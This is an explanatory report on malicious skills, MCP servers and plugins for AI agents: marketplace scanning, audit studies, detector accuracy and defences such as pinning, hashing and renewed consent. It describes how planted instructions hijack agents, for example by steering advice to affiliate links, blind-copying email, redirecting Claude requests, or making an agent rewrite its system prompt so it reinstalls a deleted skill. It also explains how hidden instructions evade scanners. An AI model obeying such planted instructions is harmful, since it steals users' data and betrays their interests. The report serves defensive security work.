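Snyk reports that its critical detectors caught 90 to 100 per cent of the confirmed malicious skills. But reviewers had found those skills by checking what the detectors flagged. A malicious skill that the detectors missed could not have entered the test, so the result doesn't show how many they miss. The comparison with skills.sh is also uneven, because it sets that catalogue's 100 most popular skills against everything on ClawHub.

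Confirmed malicious skills made up about 2 per cent of the skills in Snyk's audit, 12 per cent in Koi's and roughly 17 per cent in an analysis by Bitdefender. The figures differ partly because the companies counted different things.

### How ClawHub began to screen skills

According to Secure Blink, Steinberger first responded on 2 or 3 February by adding a feature that let users report a skill. Reporting can get a skill removed only after someone notices a problem, and a password stealer shows its victim few signs of one.

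Within days, ClawHub also began sending every new skill to VirusTotal (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). OpenClaw described the process in its announcement. VirusTotal first checks whether it has analysed an identical package before. If not, a language model reads SKILL.md and the files it refers to, then summarises what the skill would actually do. ClawHub automatically approves a skill if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks the download if it is malicious. It repeats the scan daily.

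OpenClaw cautioned that this was "not a silver bullet". A harmful instruction in ordinary language doesn't match any virus signature, so detecting it depends entirely on the language model's analysis.

ClawHub then added its own reviewer, ClawScan, an AI agent that looks for risks specific to agents. Since June 2026, ClawScan has also received results from SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that searches for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. SkillSpector's findings alone do not block a skill. ClawScan weighs them with the other scanners' results and the publisher's history, then classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. Each skill also gets a "Skill Card" that records who published it, what it can do and what the scan found.

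OpenClaw published the results for 67,453 skills. ClawScan had judged 206 of them malicious and 25,504 suspicious. The scanners behind those verdicts rarely agreed:

- VirusTotal flagged 7.75 per cent of all skills, and 150 of the 206 malicious ones.
- SkillSpector flagged 48.71 per cent of all skills, but only 14 of the 206.
- VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's own code checks all flagged the same skill in just 468 cases.

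OpenClaw's explanation is that each tool checks for something different. VirusTotal detects known malware, while SkillSpector looks for risky powers, which many legitimate skills also have. That is plausible, but ClawScan received VirusTotal's result before giving its own verdict, so it may call a skill malicious mainly when VirusTotal already has. Skills that do harm through their instructions alone could then be labelled only suspicious. That label is easy to ignore because it appeared on 38 per cent of the skills in the marketplace.

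ClawHub has kept changing its checks. An earlier version of its documentation listed VirusTotal's results as supporting evidence. The current version, OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, lists SkillSpector, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and ClawScan's own analysis. A "Pass" now means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, but OpenClaw tells users this is no guarantee.

### Five skills that stayed available

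Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks, and found five malicious skills that nothing had blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the financial charting site TradingView. They used the same kind of false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, the campaign that led ClawHub to start scanning, but with a new server and a different password stealer. More than 300 skills in ClawHavoc had used this trick. ClawHub's audit passed one of the TradingView skills and had no verdict on the other.

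The third skill delivered Atomic Stealer and exploited a limit on what scanners will process. The security company JFrog had exposed it in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

The remaining two contained no classic malware. They turned the agent to the publisher's profit.

The first, money-radar, offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from a website the publisher controlled. Each entry had an affiliate link, which pays a commission when someone signs up, and the instructions in SKILL.md required the agent to always use it. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time by editing the list, without releasing a new version of the skill. Ordinary affiliate fraud redirects a link that someone was about to click,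 but here the agent made the recommendation itself, and the user took it for impartial advice.

The second, letssendit, recruited agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. Its instructions had each agent pay into the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token at its lowest price before giving the agents any. The token would then go on public sale. Outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand and push up the price, and the operator could sell at a profit.

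Unit 42 recommends monitoring the connections that a skill makes and comparing them with its documentation. This could expose a script that quietly sends files to an unknown server. It would be less useful against money-radar, whose SKILL.md openly told the agent to contact the publisher's site. Someone had to recognise that the instructions put the publisher's interests ahead of the user's, and virus scanners don't check for motive. Requiring the user to approve every payment would be a better defence against letssendit.

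OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

### Fake skills and plugins on GitHub

A marketplace can delete a malicious skill for everyone, but people also install components directly from GitHub, where copies are harder to remove. In July 2026, the security company Island reported about 7,600 malicious repositories there, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. Public catalogues of AI tools had listed these fake tools more than 600 times. Island also warned of "AgentBaiting", in which an AI agent searching for a new skill finds a fake one.

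On 26 November 2026, AIR Security described a campaign it called TrojanPony. Since July, an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular add-ons for coding agents such as Claude Code. They included versions of a skill called ponytail, and one copy was a Claude Code plugin, a package that can contain skills and other components. The copies installed MopsStealer, a Windows program that steals passwords.

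ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) explains how the malware started. Each copy included a genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++, with a valid digital signature and a new name. The updater loaded a malicious file that the attacker had placed beside it. The signature proved who had made the updater, but not that this file was safe. In one version, the updater loaded the file during installation, before the user had asked the agent to do anything.

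GitHub no longer hosts the attacker's original account, but AIR Security still counted 487 public repositories with the malicious files. Of these, 413 were forks (copies made by other accounts), so the total doesn't show how many computers were infected. Another 20 belonged to real developers. The attacker had added the files to those using a stolen GitHub token, so a user who checked the publisher's identity would have found nothing wrong.

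One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three independent security audits. In February, Snyk had found no critical problems among that catalogue's 100 most popular skills, but a listing there evidently did not guarantee that other skills were safe.

### Fake MCP servers that ran before the first tool call

In late November, the application-security company Apiiro reported a similar campaign, which it named MIOU. The attackers published MCP servers that posed as tools for checking a trader's volume, points and eligibility for token giveaways on two cryptocurrency exchanges, Lighter and Aster. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), a user had to copy a server from GitHub and connect it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.

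Hidden code ran as soon as the agent started the server. In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server began to fetch the malware after about 18 seconds, before the agent had called any tool. One program stole data. Another replaced cryptocurrency addresses that the user copied with the attackers' own, so that the next payment would go to them.

The attackers had made the servers easy to find and made them look trustworthy. One of their repositories came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, and 1,222 looked like fakes created in batches. A bot had made nearly all of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code, so the projects looked actively maintained.

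The 23 replacement addresses had received about $49,900, at 16 November prices. Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets, but the total may include money that did not come from victims. It also leaves out whatever the attackers gained from stolen passwords.

The model played no part in running the code, so the attack needed no hidden instruction in a tool description. Even Claude Fable 5, which resisted almost every poisoned description in the Dynatrace tests, would have given no protection. The user's last chance to refuse was when connecting the server, so a request to approve the first tool call would have come too late. Once the server was connected, only a sandbox or a restriction on its network access could have limited the damage.

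## What a study of 98,380 skills found

Koi and Snyk audited ClawHub while attackers were filling it with malware. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger collection in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they gathered 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that list skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them. They counted a skill as malicious only if it showed a warning sign in a test run and two people then agreed that it was malicious.

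### From 98,380 skills to 157

The first stage was static analysis, which examines files without running them. Two of the researchers wrote 14 patterns based on known attacks and a pilot study of 200 random skills. The patterns covered the steps of an attack:

- searching for sensitive files or mapping the network;
- reading credentials;
- running commands or downloaded code;
- hiding code or instructions;
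- sending data out;
- overriding the agent's instructions or gaining extra permissions.

The researchers searched scripts using regular expressions, which match text patterns such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Harmful instructions in SKILL.md files vary too much in wording for pattern matching alone, so the researchers also used GPT-5.2 to check these files for attempts to override the user, hidden directives and pressure to act unsafely.

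This left 4,287 of the 98,380 skills, or 4.4 per cent. A match alone is weak evidence, since a legitimate weather skill may also read an API key and send a request to a server.

The researchers then ran each candidate skill three to five times, with different inputs and a 60-second limit, in an isolated container baited with fake API and SSH keys. They recorded each skill's network traffic and file access. In 762 cases they saw at least one warning sign: bait credentials leaving the container, a connection to an undocumented address, disguised code unpacking itself, or unexpected use of administrator rights.

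The two researchers who had written the patterns then separately reviewed the logs and code of all 762 skills. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably so. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools for sensitive tasks, such as managing credentials or testing a network's defences. The 157 confirmed skills made up 0.16 per cent of the collection.

The paper lists Python and Node.js among the software in the containers, but no AI agent. A skill that does harm only through its instructions needs an agent to follow them, so the test runs may have missed many such skills.

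### What the malicious skills contained

Liu and colleagues identified 632 harmful features in the 157 skills, an average of four each. They call them "vulnerabilities", a word that usually means accidental flaws. The SKILL.md files contained 532 of these harmful features (84.2 per cent), scripts contained 8.5 per cent, and configuration files contained most of the rest.

The 84.2 per cent includes commands as well as manipulative prose. A command in SKILL.md to download and run the attacker's program counts as part of that file, and downloading and running outside code was the most common harmful feature. Attacks on the agent through its instructions made up about a third of the total. A scanner that opened only the script files would still have missed most of the evidence.

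In 115 of the skills (73.2 per cent), the researchers found behaviour that nobody could have guessed from the public description. Nearly half of these "shadow features" were connections to undisclosed addresses, 18.4 per cent were conditions that triggered an action, and only 11 per cent were disguised code. Liu and colleagues therefore think the most productive single check is to compare a skill's description with its behaviour.

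One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills and passed each off as a different brand, in industries from finance to healthcare. All 85 shared 26 identical lines of text. In those lines, the publisher assured users that their credentials were never transmitted, while the skills installed code from an outside server. A registry could detect a group like this with little effort by comparing new skills with one another.

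This publisher accounts for 370 of the 632 harmful features, so its habits strongly affect the averages. But the finding about SKILL.md does not depend on this publisher. Even if all 370 of its harmful features were in that file, at least 162 of the other 262 (62 per cent) were there too.

### Data thieves and agent hijackers

The researchers describe two main types of malicious skill. The 110 data thieves downloaded and ran outside code but did not try to override the agent's instructions. The 16 agent hijackers did the reverse. Of the rest, eight did both and 23 did neither.

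Only 7 per cent of the 118 skills that ran outside code also tried to override instructions, compared with 41 per cent of the other 39. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence of two separate strategies. However, at least 75 of the 110 skills that stole data came from the publisher with the 85 brands, so the contrast partly reflects one publisher's template.

The distinction is still useful to defenders because the two types leave different traces. Monitoring software can record a data thief downloading a program, reading a credentials file or contacting an unfamiliar server, but an agent hijacker may do none of these things.

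One of the hijackers was an email skill whose instructions had the agent blind-copy an outside address on messages to several recipients, without asking or telling the user. The agent would send the messages from the user's account with its normal email tool. This would look like ordinary email to malware monitoring software, so catching the skill requires reading its instructions or checking the recipients.

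Anyone other than the author who installed the skill would have been copying their email to a stranger, but the author may not have intended this. They might have written it for personal use, wanting copies of their own messages without the agent asking about it. Readers can't check whose address it was because the researchers replaced the real one before publication.

A detector that reads only a skill's instructions has the opposite weakness, because it can miss harmful behaviour found only in the bundled code. *SkillScreen* (2026) presents a detector that scores a skill's Markdown text and leaves such behaviour to other tools.

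*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* measured how well fixed rules detect attacks written in ordinary language. On one set of such attacks, the rules in skill-scanner caught 7.5 per cent of the malicious skills, and those in SkillSpector caught 11.8 per cent. When the scanners also used a language model, skill-scanner caught 96.8 per cent and SkillSpector 64.5 per cent.

Some skills need both kinds of check. Liu and colleagues found a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with 487 lines of instructions instead of 484. The three added lines triggered the hidden upload, disguised as a backup, that Schmotz and colleagues had demonstrated in October 2025. A reviewer who knew which skill had been copied could spot the change immediately by comparing the two.

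The copy may have been a research demonstration. Zhao and colleagues reproduce what appears to be the same skill, and the skill's upload server shares a name with SkillJect, a published research attack. Even so, the copy could have uploaded the files of anyone who used it.

Six other skills fitted neither type and targeted the assistant itself. One, called Plan Refine, redirected every request for a Claude model through an outside server, which could then read the user's prompts, code and documents.

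### Dormant triggers and the true total

Liu and colleagues describe their 157 confirmed cases as a lower bound. To estimate what they had missed, they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates that matched a static pattern but were not confirmed. They attributed 93.2 per cent of the sample to dormant triggers, meaning conditions that the short test had not met, such as a later date or a production server's name. Another 4.9 per cent were legitimate security tools, and the remaining 1.9 per cent were attacks that needed more than one session to work.

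If the 1.9 per cent rate held across all 4,130 candidates, there would be about 78 missed attacks. That would raise the total to 235, or 0.24 per cent of the collection. If every dormant trigger were also malicious, the total would be about 4,080, or just over 4 per cent.

A trigger alone does not show that a skill is malicious, although the paper's appendix calls these skills "dormant malware". Many legitimate programs check whether they are on a production server or have administrator rights before they act. Whether a skill is malicious depends on what it does once the condition is met, and the paper does not break that down for the sample.

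The larger total also conflicts with other parts of the study. It would mean that about 95 per cent of the skills matching a static pattern were malicious, yet the researchers added the later stages because patterns could not reliably distinguish malicious behaviour from normal functions. A random sample of 413 should have included about 60 of the 605 skills that the reviewers had already rejected, mostly as benign tools. Only about 20 skills in the sample were classed as legitimate, so the two reviews seem to have applied different standards.

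The count of 157 may also be too high. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* re-examined the 157 skills and judged 95 malicious and 34 benign. It judged the other 28 either risky but not malicious, or unclear in intent. The 95 make up just under 0.1 per cent of the 98,380 skills studied.

Liu and colleagues report that 99.6 per cent of their method's alarms were correct. But they took the malicious examples for that test from their own confirmed list, so the test could not reveal mistakes in the list. They also cite the registries' removal of all 157 skills as independent confirmation. If the second review is right, 34 of those skills were harmless.

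Nobody has checked most of the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. The best-supported estimate is therefore that between 0.1 and 0.24 per cent of the skills in these registries were malicious in January 2026, plus an unknown number whose attacks the patterns missed or the tests did not trigger.

### Why published shares run from 0.16 to 26.1 per cent

Other counts are far higher. The highest in the table below comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers.

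| Share | What it measures | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Malicious after a test run and review (Liu and colleagues) | 98,380 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 |
| 0.95% | Malicious after program analysis, test runs and review (Zhao and colleagues) | 66,157 from ClawHub, April 2026 |
| 1.9% | Malicious after human review (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, for Snyk) | 3,984 from ClawHub and skills.sh, February 2026 |
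| 11.9% | Malicious according to Koi's audit | 2,857 from ClawHub, February 2026 |
| About 17% | Malicious according to Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills, early 2026 |
| 26.1% | At least one security weakness, deliberate or not (*Agent Skills in the Wild*) | 31,132 from public registries |

The 26.1 per cent figure measures something different from the others because it includes honest developers' mistakes. Definitions also matter in ESET's *security in ai agent platforms*, which found that 33 per cent of the skills it analysed communicated over the internet without any checks or limits, but under 1 per cent sent gathered data to an outside destination. Automatic warnings also produce high figures. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that at least one scanner flagged 19.29 per cent of the skills on skills.sh.

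Timing explains much of the difference between the counts of malicious skills. Liu and colleagues took their snapshot in January, from registries that collect skills from GitHub, while Koi examined ClawHub days after the ClawHavoc campaign began. Without that campaign's skills, the malicious share in Koi's sample falls to about 0.2 per cent, close to Liu and colleagues' figure.

Malicious skills in the later ClawHub count were similarly concentrated, with two publishers making 88 per cent of the 627 that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. Without those two publishers, the malicious share is about 0.1 per cent. A few publishers can upload hundreds of near-copies in a short time, so these percentages depend heavily on whether a large campaign was under way. Public datasets are also repetitive. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combined 8,414 records of malicious skills, which reduced to 4,588 families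 of structurally similar skills.

A user's chance of installing a malicious skill also depends on which skills people download, so these shares don't measure it. Zenity (2026) reported one malicious skill with more than 250,000 installs, and a skill that widely installed can do more damage than hundreds that nobody uses.

### Detection by rules, language models and test runs

Language models are useful for semantic detection, which judges what a skill's instructions mean. For *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), VirusTotal analysed 35,878 submitted skills and classified 6,637 (18.5 per cent) as malicious. Of those, 62 per cent contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions. The 18.5 per cent figure isn't an estimate for any registry, since people may be more likely to submit skills they already suspect.

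Most of the malicious skills contained nothing hidden from someone who read the files, but 90 had the harmful instruction after a long run of blank lines, inside a comment that web pages do not display, or in invisible characters. VirusTotal advises reviewers to read the raw file to the end and to strip out invisible characters before scanning. Some scanners stop before the end of long files, so they can miss an instruction that a person reading the whole file would find.

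Program analysis, the method behind Zhao and colleagues' scanner, follows data through a skill's text and code together. The scanner gives every value three labels. Trust, *t*, runs from 0 for a fully trusted source to 3 for an uncontrolled one. Sensitivity, *s*, runs from 0 for public data to 4 for secrets. The set *C* records the operations that produced the value, such as reading a file. When two values combine, the result has the labels

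(max(*t*₁, *t*₂), max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂).

When data is combined, the scanner gives the result the lowest trust and highest sensitivity found in any of its parts. For example, if a skill encodes a private key and joins it to harmless text, the result keeps the key's sensitivity. The scanner raises an alarm when a value with a sensitivity of 3 or more reaches an operation that sends data over the network. It can still miss confidential data in a file whose name doesn't indicate its contents.

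Zhao and colleagues also ran other methods on their scanner's test set. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of malicious skills caught. Results for methods that use a language model are averages over five models.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Program analysis across text and code | 80.2% | 95.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's language-model agent | 82.0% | 84.3% |
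| SkillSpector, rules and a language model | 63.3% | 88.2% |
| Skill-scanner, rules and a language model | 62.8% | 89.7% |
| SkillFortify, rules only | 57.2% | 91.5% |
| The method of Liu and colleagues, run again | 66.3% | 36.1% |

The last row is surprising because many of the malicious test skills came from the list Liu and colleagues compiled. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as relying on a language model and do not mention the isolated runs, so they may not have tested the full procedure.

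Scores also change with the test set and the model. The detector skill-vetter did best in the larger comparison in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, with 95.7 per cent precision and 93 per cent recall. It wrongly blocked 6.3 per cent of harmless skills when it used the model Qwen3.6, but 30.8 per cent when it used GPT-5.4. Even with a single model, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent results. When it checked 129 skills from Liu and colleagues' list three times, its verdict changed on 64.3 per cent of them.

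Even the best of these results would mean thousands of false alarms in a real registry. In a collection like the one Liu and colleagues studied, with 157 malicious skills among 98,380, skill-vetter would catch about 146 of the malicious skills but also block roughly 6,200 harmless ones. Many false alarms come from skills that use credentials in ordinary ways. One skill for making phone calls was blocked for sending its API key to the service that had issued it.

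In 151 of the 177 attacks it missed, skill-vetter detected the harmful instruction but dismissed it. In 92 of those cases, it did so because the skill contained no code to carry the instruction out, a criterion that will often make an agent hijacker look safe.

Dynamic detection avoids some of these errors by observing what a skill does when it runs. In August 2026, Zenity released AI Total, a free service in which a live agent uses a skill inside a sandbox with bait credentials and files. The service records the agent's actions, the files it touches and the addresses it contacts, then compares them with what the skill is supposed to do. Because the agent follows the skill's written instructions, this method can expose attacks that contain no code and instructions that the skill fetches from the web only when it runs.

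Zenity found dozens of malicious skills this way. More than 30 per cent of the dangerous ones got the agent to download and run malware. Another skill contained instructions for the agent to change its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. The company's announcement gives no precision or recall figures, so nobody can compare AI Total with the methods in the table. Test runs also cannot rule out a dormant trigger, and other agents may follow an instruction that the sandboxed agent refused.

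Static and dynamic checks work better in sequence. Zhao and colleagues' scanner narrowed 66,157 ClawHub skills to 2,473 candidates. The researchers then ran the candidates and reviewed them by hand to confirm the 627. When they checked ClawHub again on 15 July 2026, they could identify only 23 of those skills, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

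## Components that change after they are approved

A scan covers only the version of a component that existed at the time. Publishers can change most components afterwards, so people who chose a harmless version may later receive a harmful one without doing anything. Security engineers call this a "time of check to time of use" problem. An email connector from September 2025 shows how small the change can be.

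### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their own software. Its MCP server, whose code was on GitHub, let an assistant send messages through a Postmark account. According to Koi, someone else copied that code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. The publisher used a real name and had legitimate projects on GitHub.

Koi counted 15 versions that did only what users expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied outgoing email to the publisher. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. Koi called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

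Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, so the tool was harmless for two days at most. Koi's account suggests that developers had relied on it for much longer. The number of versions is therefore poor evidence of how long a tool has been in safe use.

Neither the model nor the user had much chance of noticing the copies. The server's code added the extra recipient after the model had written its call, so a confirmation window showing every argument would have displayed the email as the user wanted it. The server then reported success with the intended recipient and the subject. Version 1.0.18 still identified itself to host assistants as version 1.0.0.

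In the code that Snyk published, only the tool for ordinary messages made copies, not the one for messages based on a template.

### How much email the publisher received

Koi estimated the number of stolen emails in two steps:

- 1,500 downloads a week × 20 per cent in active use = 300 organisations
- 300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Only the 1,500 is a count. Koi said it guessed the other numbers. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total, which fits a package that was on npm for no more than about ten days. But as with the fake n8n nodes, many of these downloads may have been automatic, because the package had many versions in two days. If only 2 per cent of the downloads were in active use, the same calculation gives 300 to 1,500 emails a day. Users who kept an earlier version sent nothing to the publisher.

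Postmark replied that it had no part in the package and had not published its MCP server on npm. Its own service was unaffected. It advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

The publisher did not answer Koi's questions but had deleted the package from npm by 25 September. Copies already on users' machines kept working and copying email.

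### The cloned skills on skills.sh

An attacker used a similar method on skills.sh, the skill catalogue run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes the campaign, which the researchers made public in August 2026. The campaign mainly targeted users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills.

- On 2 July, the attacker copied Paperclip's whole public repository to a GitHub account with a similar name.
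- By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh, and one already showed 2,264 installs. The skill files were still identical to the originals.
- On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide containing a harmful command. The skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list the same day.
- Late on 1 August, Zenity Labs noticed the skills, which were trending again.
- On 2 August, Vercel removed the listings, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the repositories.

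The main skill files described legitimate work. The harmful command was in a separate setup guide, which the agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills did not contain the command but sent the agent to another skill that led to it. A reviewer who read only the main file of each skill would have found nothing wrong.

The command downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program looked in 127 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, including the settings of AI coding tools.

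The attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. A scanner can recognise the code of a password stealer inside a package, whereas the setup guide contained only installation instructions and a command to fetch the program.

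### Why 1.7 million installs is not 1.7 million victims

By early August, the skills in the Paperclip family had more than 1.7 million installs in total, a figure Zenity Labs reached by adding up the skills.sh count for each skill. skills.sh counts installations rather than people, so someone who installs a skill on two machines is counted twice. Several of the skills had close to 300,000 installs each, as one would expect if many people installed the whole set. Someone who installed six skills at once would add six to the total.

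Installing one of the skills did not by itself run the program that stole credentials. In the main version of the attack, the agent also had to open the setup guide and follow it, and it might have had no reason to do so if the user already had Paperclip running. Some installs also took place before 11 July, while the skill files were still clean. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost data. It advises users to treat a machine as compromised if the malware ran there, and to investigate any other machine that had the skills.

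Vercel and Microsoft acted within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, but they could only stop new installations. Installing a skill copies its folder to the user's machine, and deleting the catalogue entry does not remove that copy. Users had to remove the skills themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Other repositories and catalogues may still hold copies of the instructions.

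### The package, the tool description and the web page

In both of these cases, the attacker changed the package, which is the set of files that a user installs. Users receive the new files when they reinstall or update the component, and some host assistants update components automatically.

A tool description can change without a new package, because an MCP server sends it whenever the host assistant requests the list of tools. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp test, the malicious server showed a harmless description until the user approved it, then changed it. If the server runs on the publisher's machine, the publisher can also change its code, and the user receives no file to inspect.

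A component may also tell the agent to read a web page. The owner of the page can then change the agent's instructions without changing the package or the tool descriptions.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, worked this way without any proven malice. Agents joined by installing a skill, which told them to return to Moltbook's website every few hours, fetch a page of instructions and follow it. This let the operator add features without asking anyone to reinstall the skill. But the operator, or someone who had broken into the site, could have used the same page to send a harmful instruction to every agent that followed it. Willison pointed out this danger soon after the launch. Scanning the skill again would not have revealed the instruction, because the skill's files did not need to change.

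A single skill can reach many agents. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* mentions an earlier experiment, from June 2026, in which a skill the company built gave it control of more than 26,000 agents. The company also reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. These figures come from AIR Security itself, which sells a marketplace and filter for agent add-ons that compete with the open catalogues it criticises.

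### Fixed versions

The simplest protection against a changed package is to install one fixed version and stay on it, which developers call pinning. Someone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would not have received the line that copied email. npm does not let a publisher put new code under an old version number, so the number fairly reliably identifies the code a user will get.

Plugins for coding agents often come straight from a code repository. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that Claude Code plugin updates had no version pinning, so a user who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was then on the repository's default branch, its main line of development. A marketplace can prevent this by pinning each plugin to a commit, a saved state of the code.

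Pinning also blocks fixes. The abandoned MCP servers that Glow studied are dangerous because nobody will fix their flaws, and a pinned component's flaws also remain unfixed if nobody reviews and installs newer versions.

A compromise is to wait before updating, so that others have time to find a problem. A two-week wait would have been long enough to avoid postmark-mcp, which disappeared from npm within ten days of its first release, but not the cloned Paperclip skills.

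### What a hash guarantees

Unlike a version number, which is only a label, a cryptographic hash is computed from the contents of the files. The hash is a short string regardless of the files' size, and changing a single character in them produces a different hash.

Let *x* be the files that someone approved, *y* the files about to run, and *H* the hash function. The host assistant saves *H*(*x*) at approval and later runs *y* only if

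*H*(*y*) = *H*(*x*).

With SHA-256, a common hash function, an attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find two different sets of files with the same hash, which is more than any computer can make. So if the hashes match, the files can be treated as the ones the person approved.

If the saved hash covered the whole folder, this check would have caught the setup guide that the attacker added on 11 July, but only for people who had installed the skills before then. Anyone who installed them later would have saved the hash of the malicious version, so their checks would have passed.

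A match therefore does not show that the files are safe. Clean Minutes, for example, would pass every time.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

A hash protects the user only if the software compares it with the files received. In September 2026, AIR Security reported that the widely used coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI had skipped this comparison. The company named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

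The marketplaces had pinned plugins to a commit hash, a string of 40 characters that identifies one exact state of the code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains how this pinning failed. The agents used Git, the program that manages the code, to fetch the version with that hash. But Git also has named branches, which are separate lines of development, and a branch name can be identical to a commit hash. When a name matched both, Git used the branch. Whoever controlled the repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of the same flaw.

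The agents used the hash only to look up the code, so the attacker did not have to break the hash function. The fix, which Constantin notes takes one line, is to identify the code that arrives, compare it with the pin, and stop if they differ.

An attacker first needed control of a plugin's repository, for example through a stolen account. Sakis (2026) points out in *Plugin4Shell* that if automatic updates were on, the user then did not have to click on anything to receive the attacker's code. This could happen even if the user had chosen a trusted marketplace that reviewed and pinned every plugin.

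AIR Security wrote that the flaw affected millions of agents, but that figure reflects how many people use these products, not how many attackers reached. The main version of the attack required a plugin hosted on a service that allows branch names of this kind, which GitHub does not. A marketplace could therefore have blocked that version by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would not have protected Gemini CLI.

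AIR Security told the companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared its account with the companies' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Fixed version | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June; the release notes did not mention the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The list of changes included the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub's documentation still described pinned plugins as protected from branch changes |
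| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google was retiring the product for most users |

Claude Code users deciding whether to update would not have learned from the release notes that this version mattered. The Hacker News reported that, as of 18 September, none of the companies had published a security advisory and the flaw had no number in the public CVE list, which many organisations use to decide what to update.

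### Code and instructions from outside the package

Even a correct hash check protects only the files that the hash covers, and many packages depend on other packages. The postmark-mcp package listed five dependencies (the MCP software kit, dotenv, node-fetch, postmark and zod), each with a minimum version, and allowed npm to install later compatible versions. Two people could therefore install the same version of postmark-mcp on different days and get different code. Developers can prevent this with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every dependency.

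A hash of a skill's folder does not cover a page like Moltbook's or a program that the skill downloads later. The hash of the Paperclip setup guide would have stayed the same even if the attacker had put a new program on the server.

A self-contained package removes this gap by including all the code and instructions it needs. A reviewer can then read everything, and a single hash can be used to detect later changes to any of it. n8n partly does this by banning outside dependencies in verified nodes. A registry could similarly reject skills that tell the agent to fetch further instructions.

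Some components cannot be self-contained because they need current data, such as today's forecast for a weather tool or new posts for a social network. A registry can allow these components to fetch data but forbid them to fetch instructions, but the model cannot reliably distinguish between the two. The host assistant therefore still has to limit what the agent can do after it reads the fetched content.

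### Renewed consent

A host assistant can apply the same comparison to tool descriptions. When the user approves a tool, the assistant saves a hash of the tool's name, description and list of inputs. If the server later sends a different version of any of these, the assistant stops using the tool until the user has seen and approved the change. In the WhatsApp test, this check would have revealed the replacement before the model read it.

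The settings that start an MCP server need the same protection. Canyon Road lists a flaw called MCPoison, which the security company Check Point reported in August 2025. Someone could change the settings after the user had approved them, and the new command would then run each time the user opened the project. Approval should have applied only to the settings the user had seen.

Asking users for consent again when a tool's description or inputs change would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because both stayed the same. The only notable difference Snyk found between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 was the added recipient in the code. Protecting against that attack also requires checking the package.

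Honest publishers also reword their descriptions and add tools, and a user who gets a new approval request every week may soon approve them all without reading them. Showing only the changed words would make the requests easier to review. An organisation can also have an administrator review changes once for everyone. OpenAI similarly holds back new tools in ChatGPT plugins with remote servers until it has approved them.

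### Removing copies that people have installed

Remote removal would let a registry or host assistant disable a malicious component on machines that already have it. Host assistants could regularly download a list of banned components and refuse to load any component on it. This could have stopped postmark-mcp from copying email, even on machines whose owners never heard about the attack.

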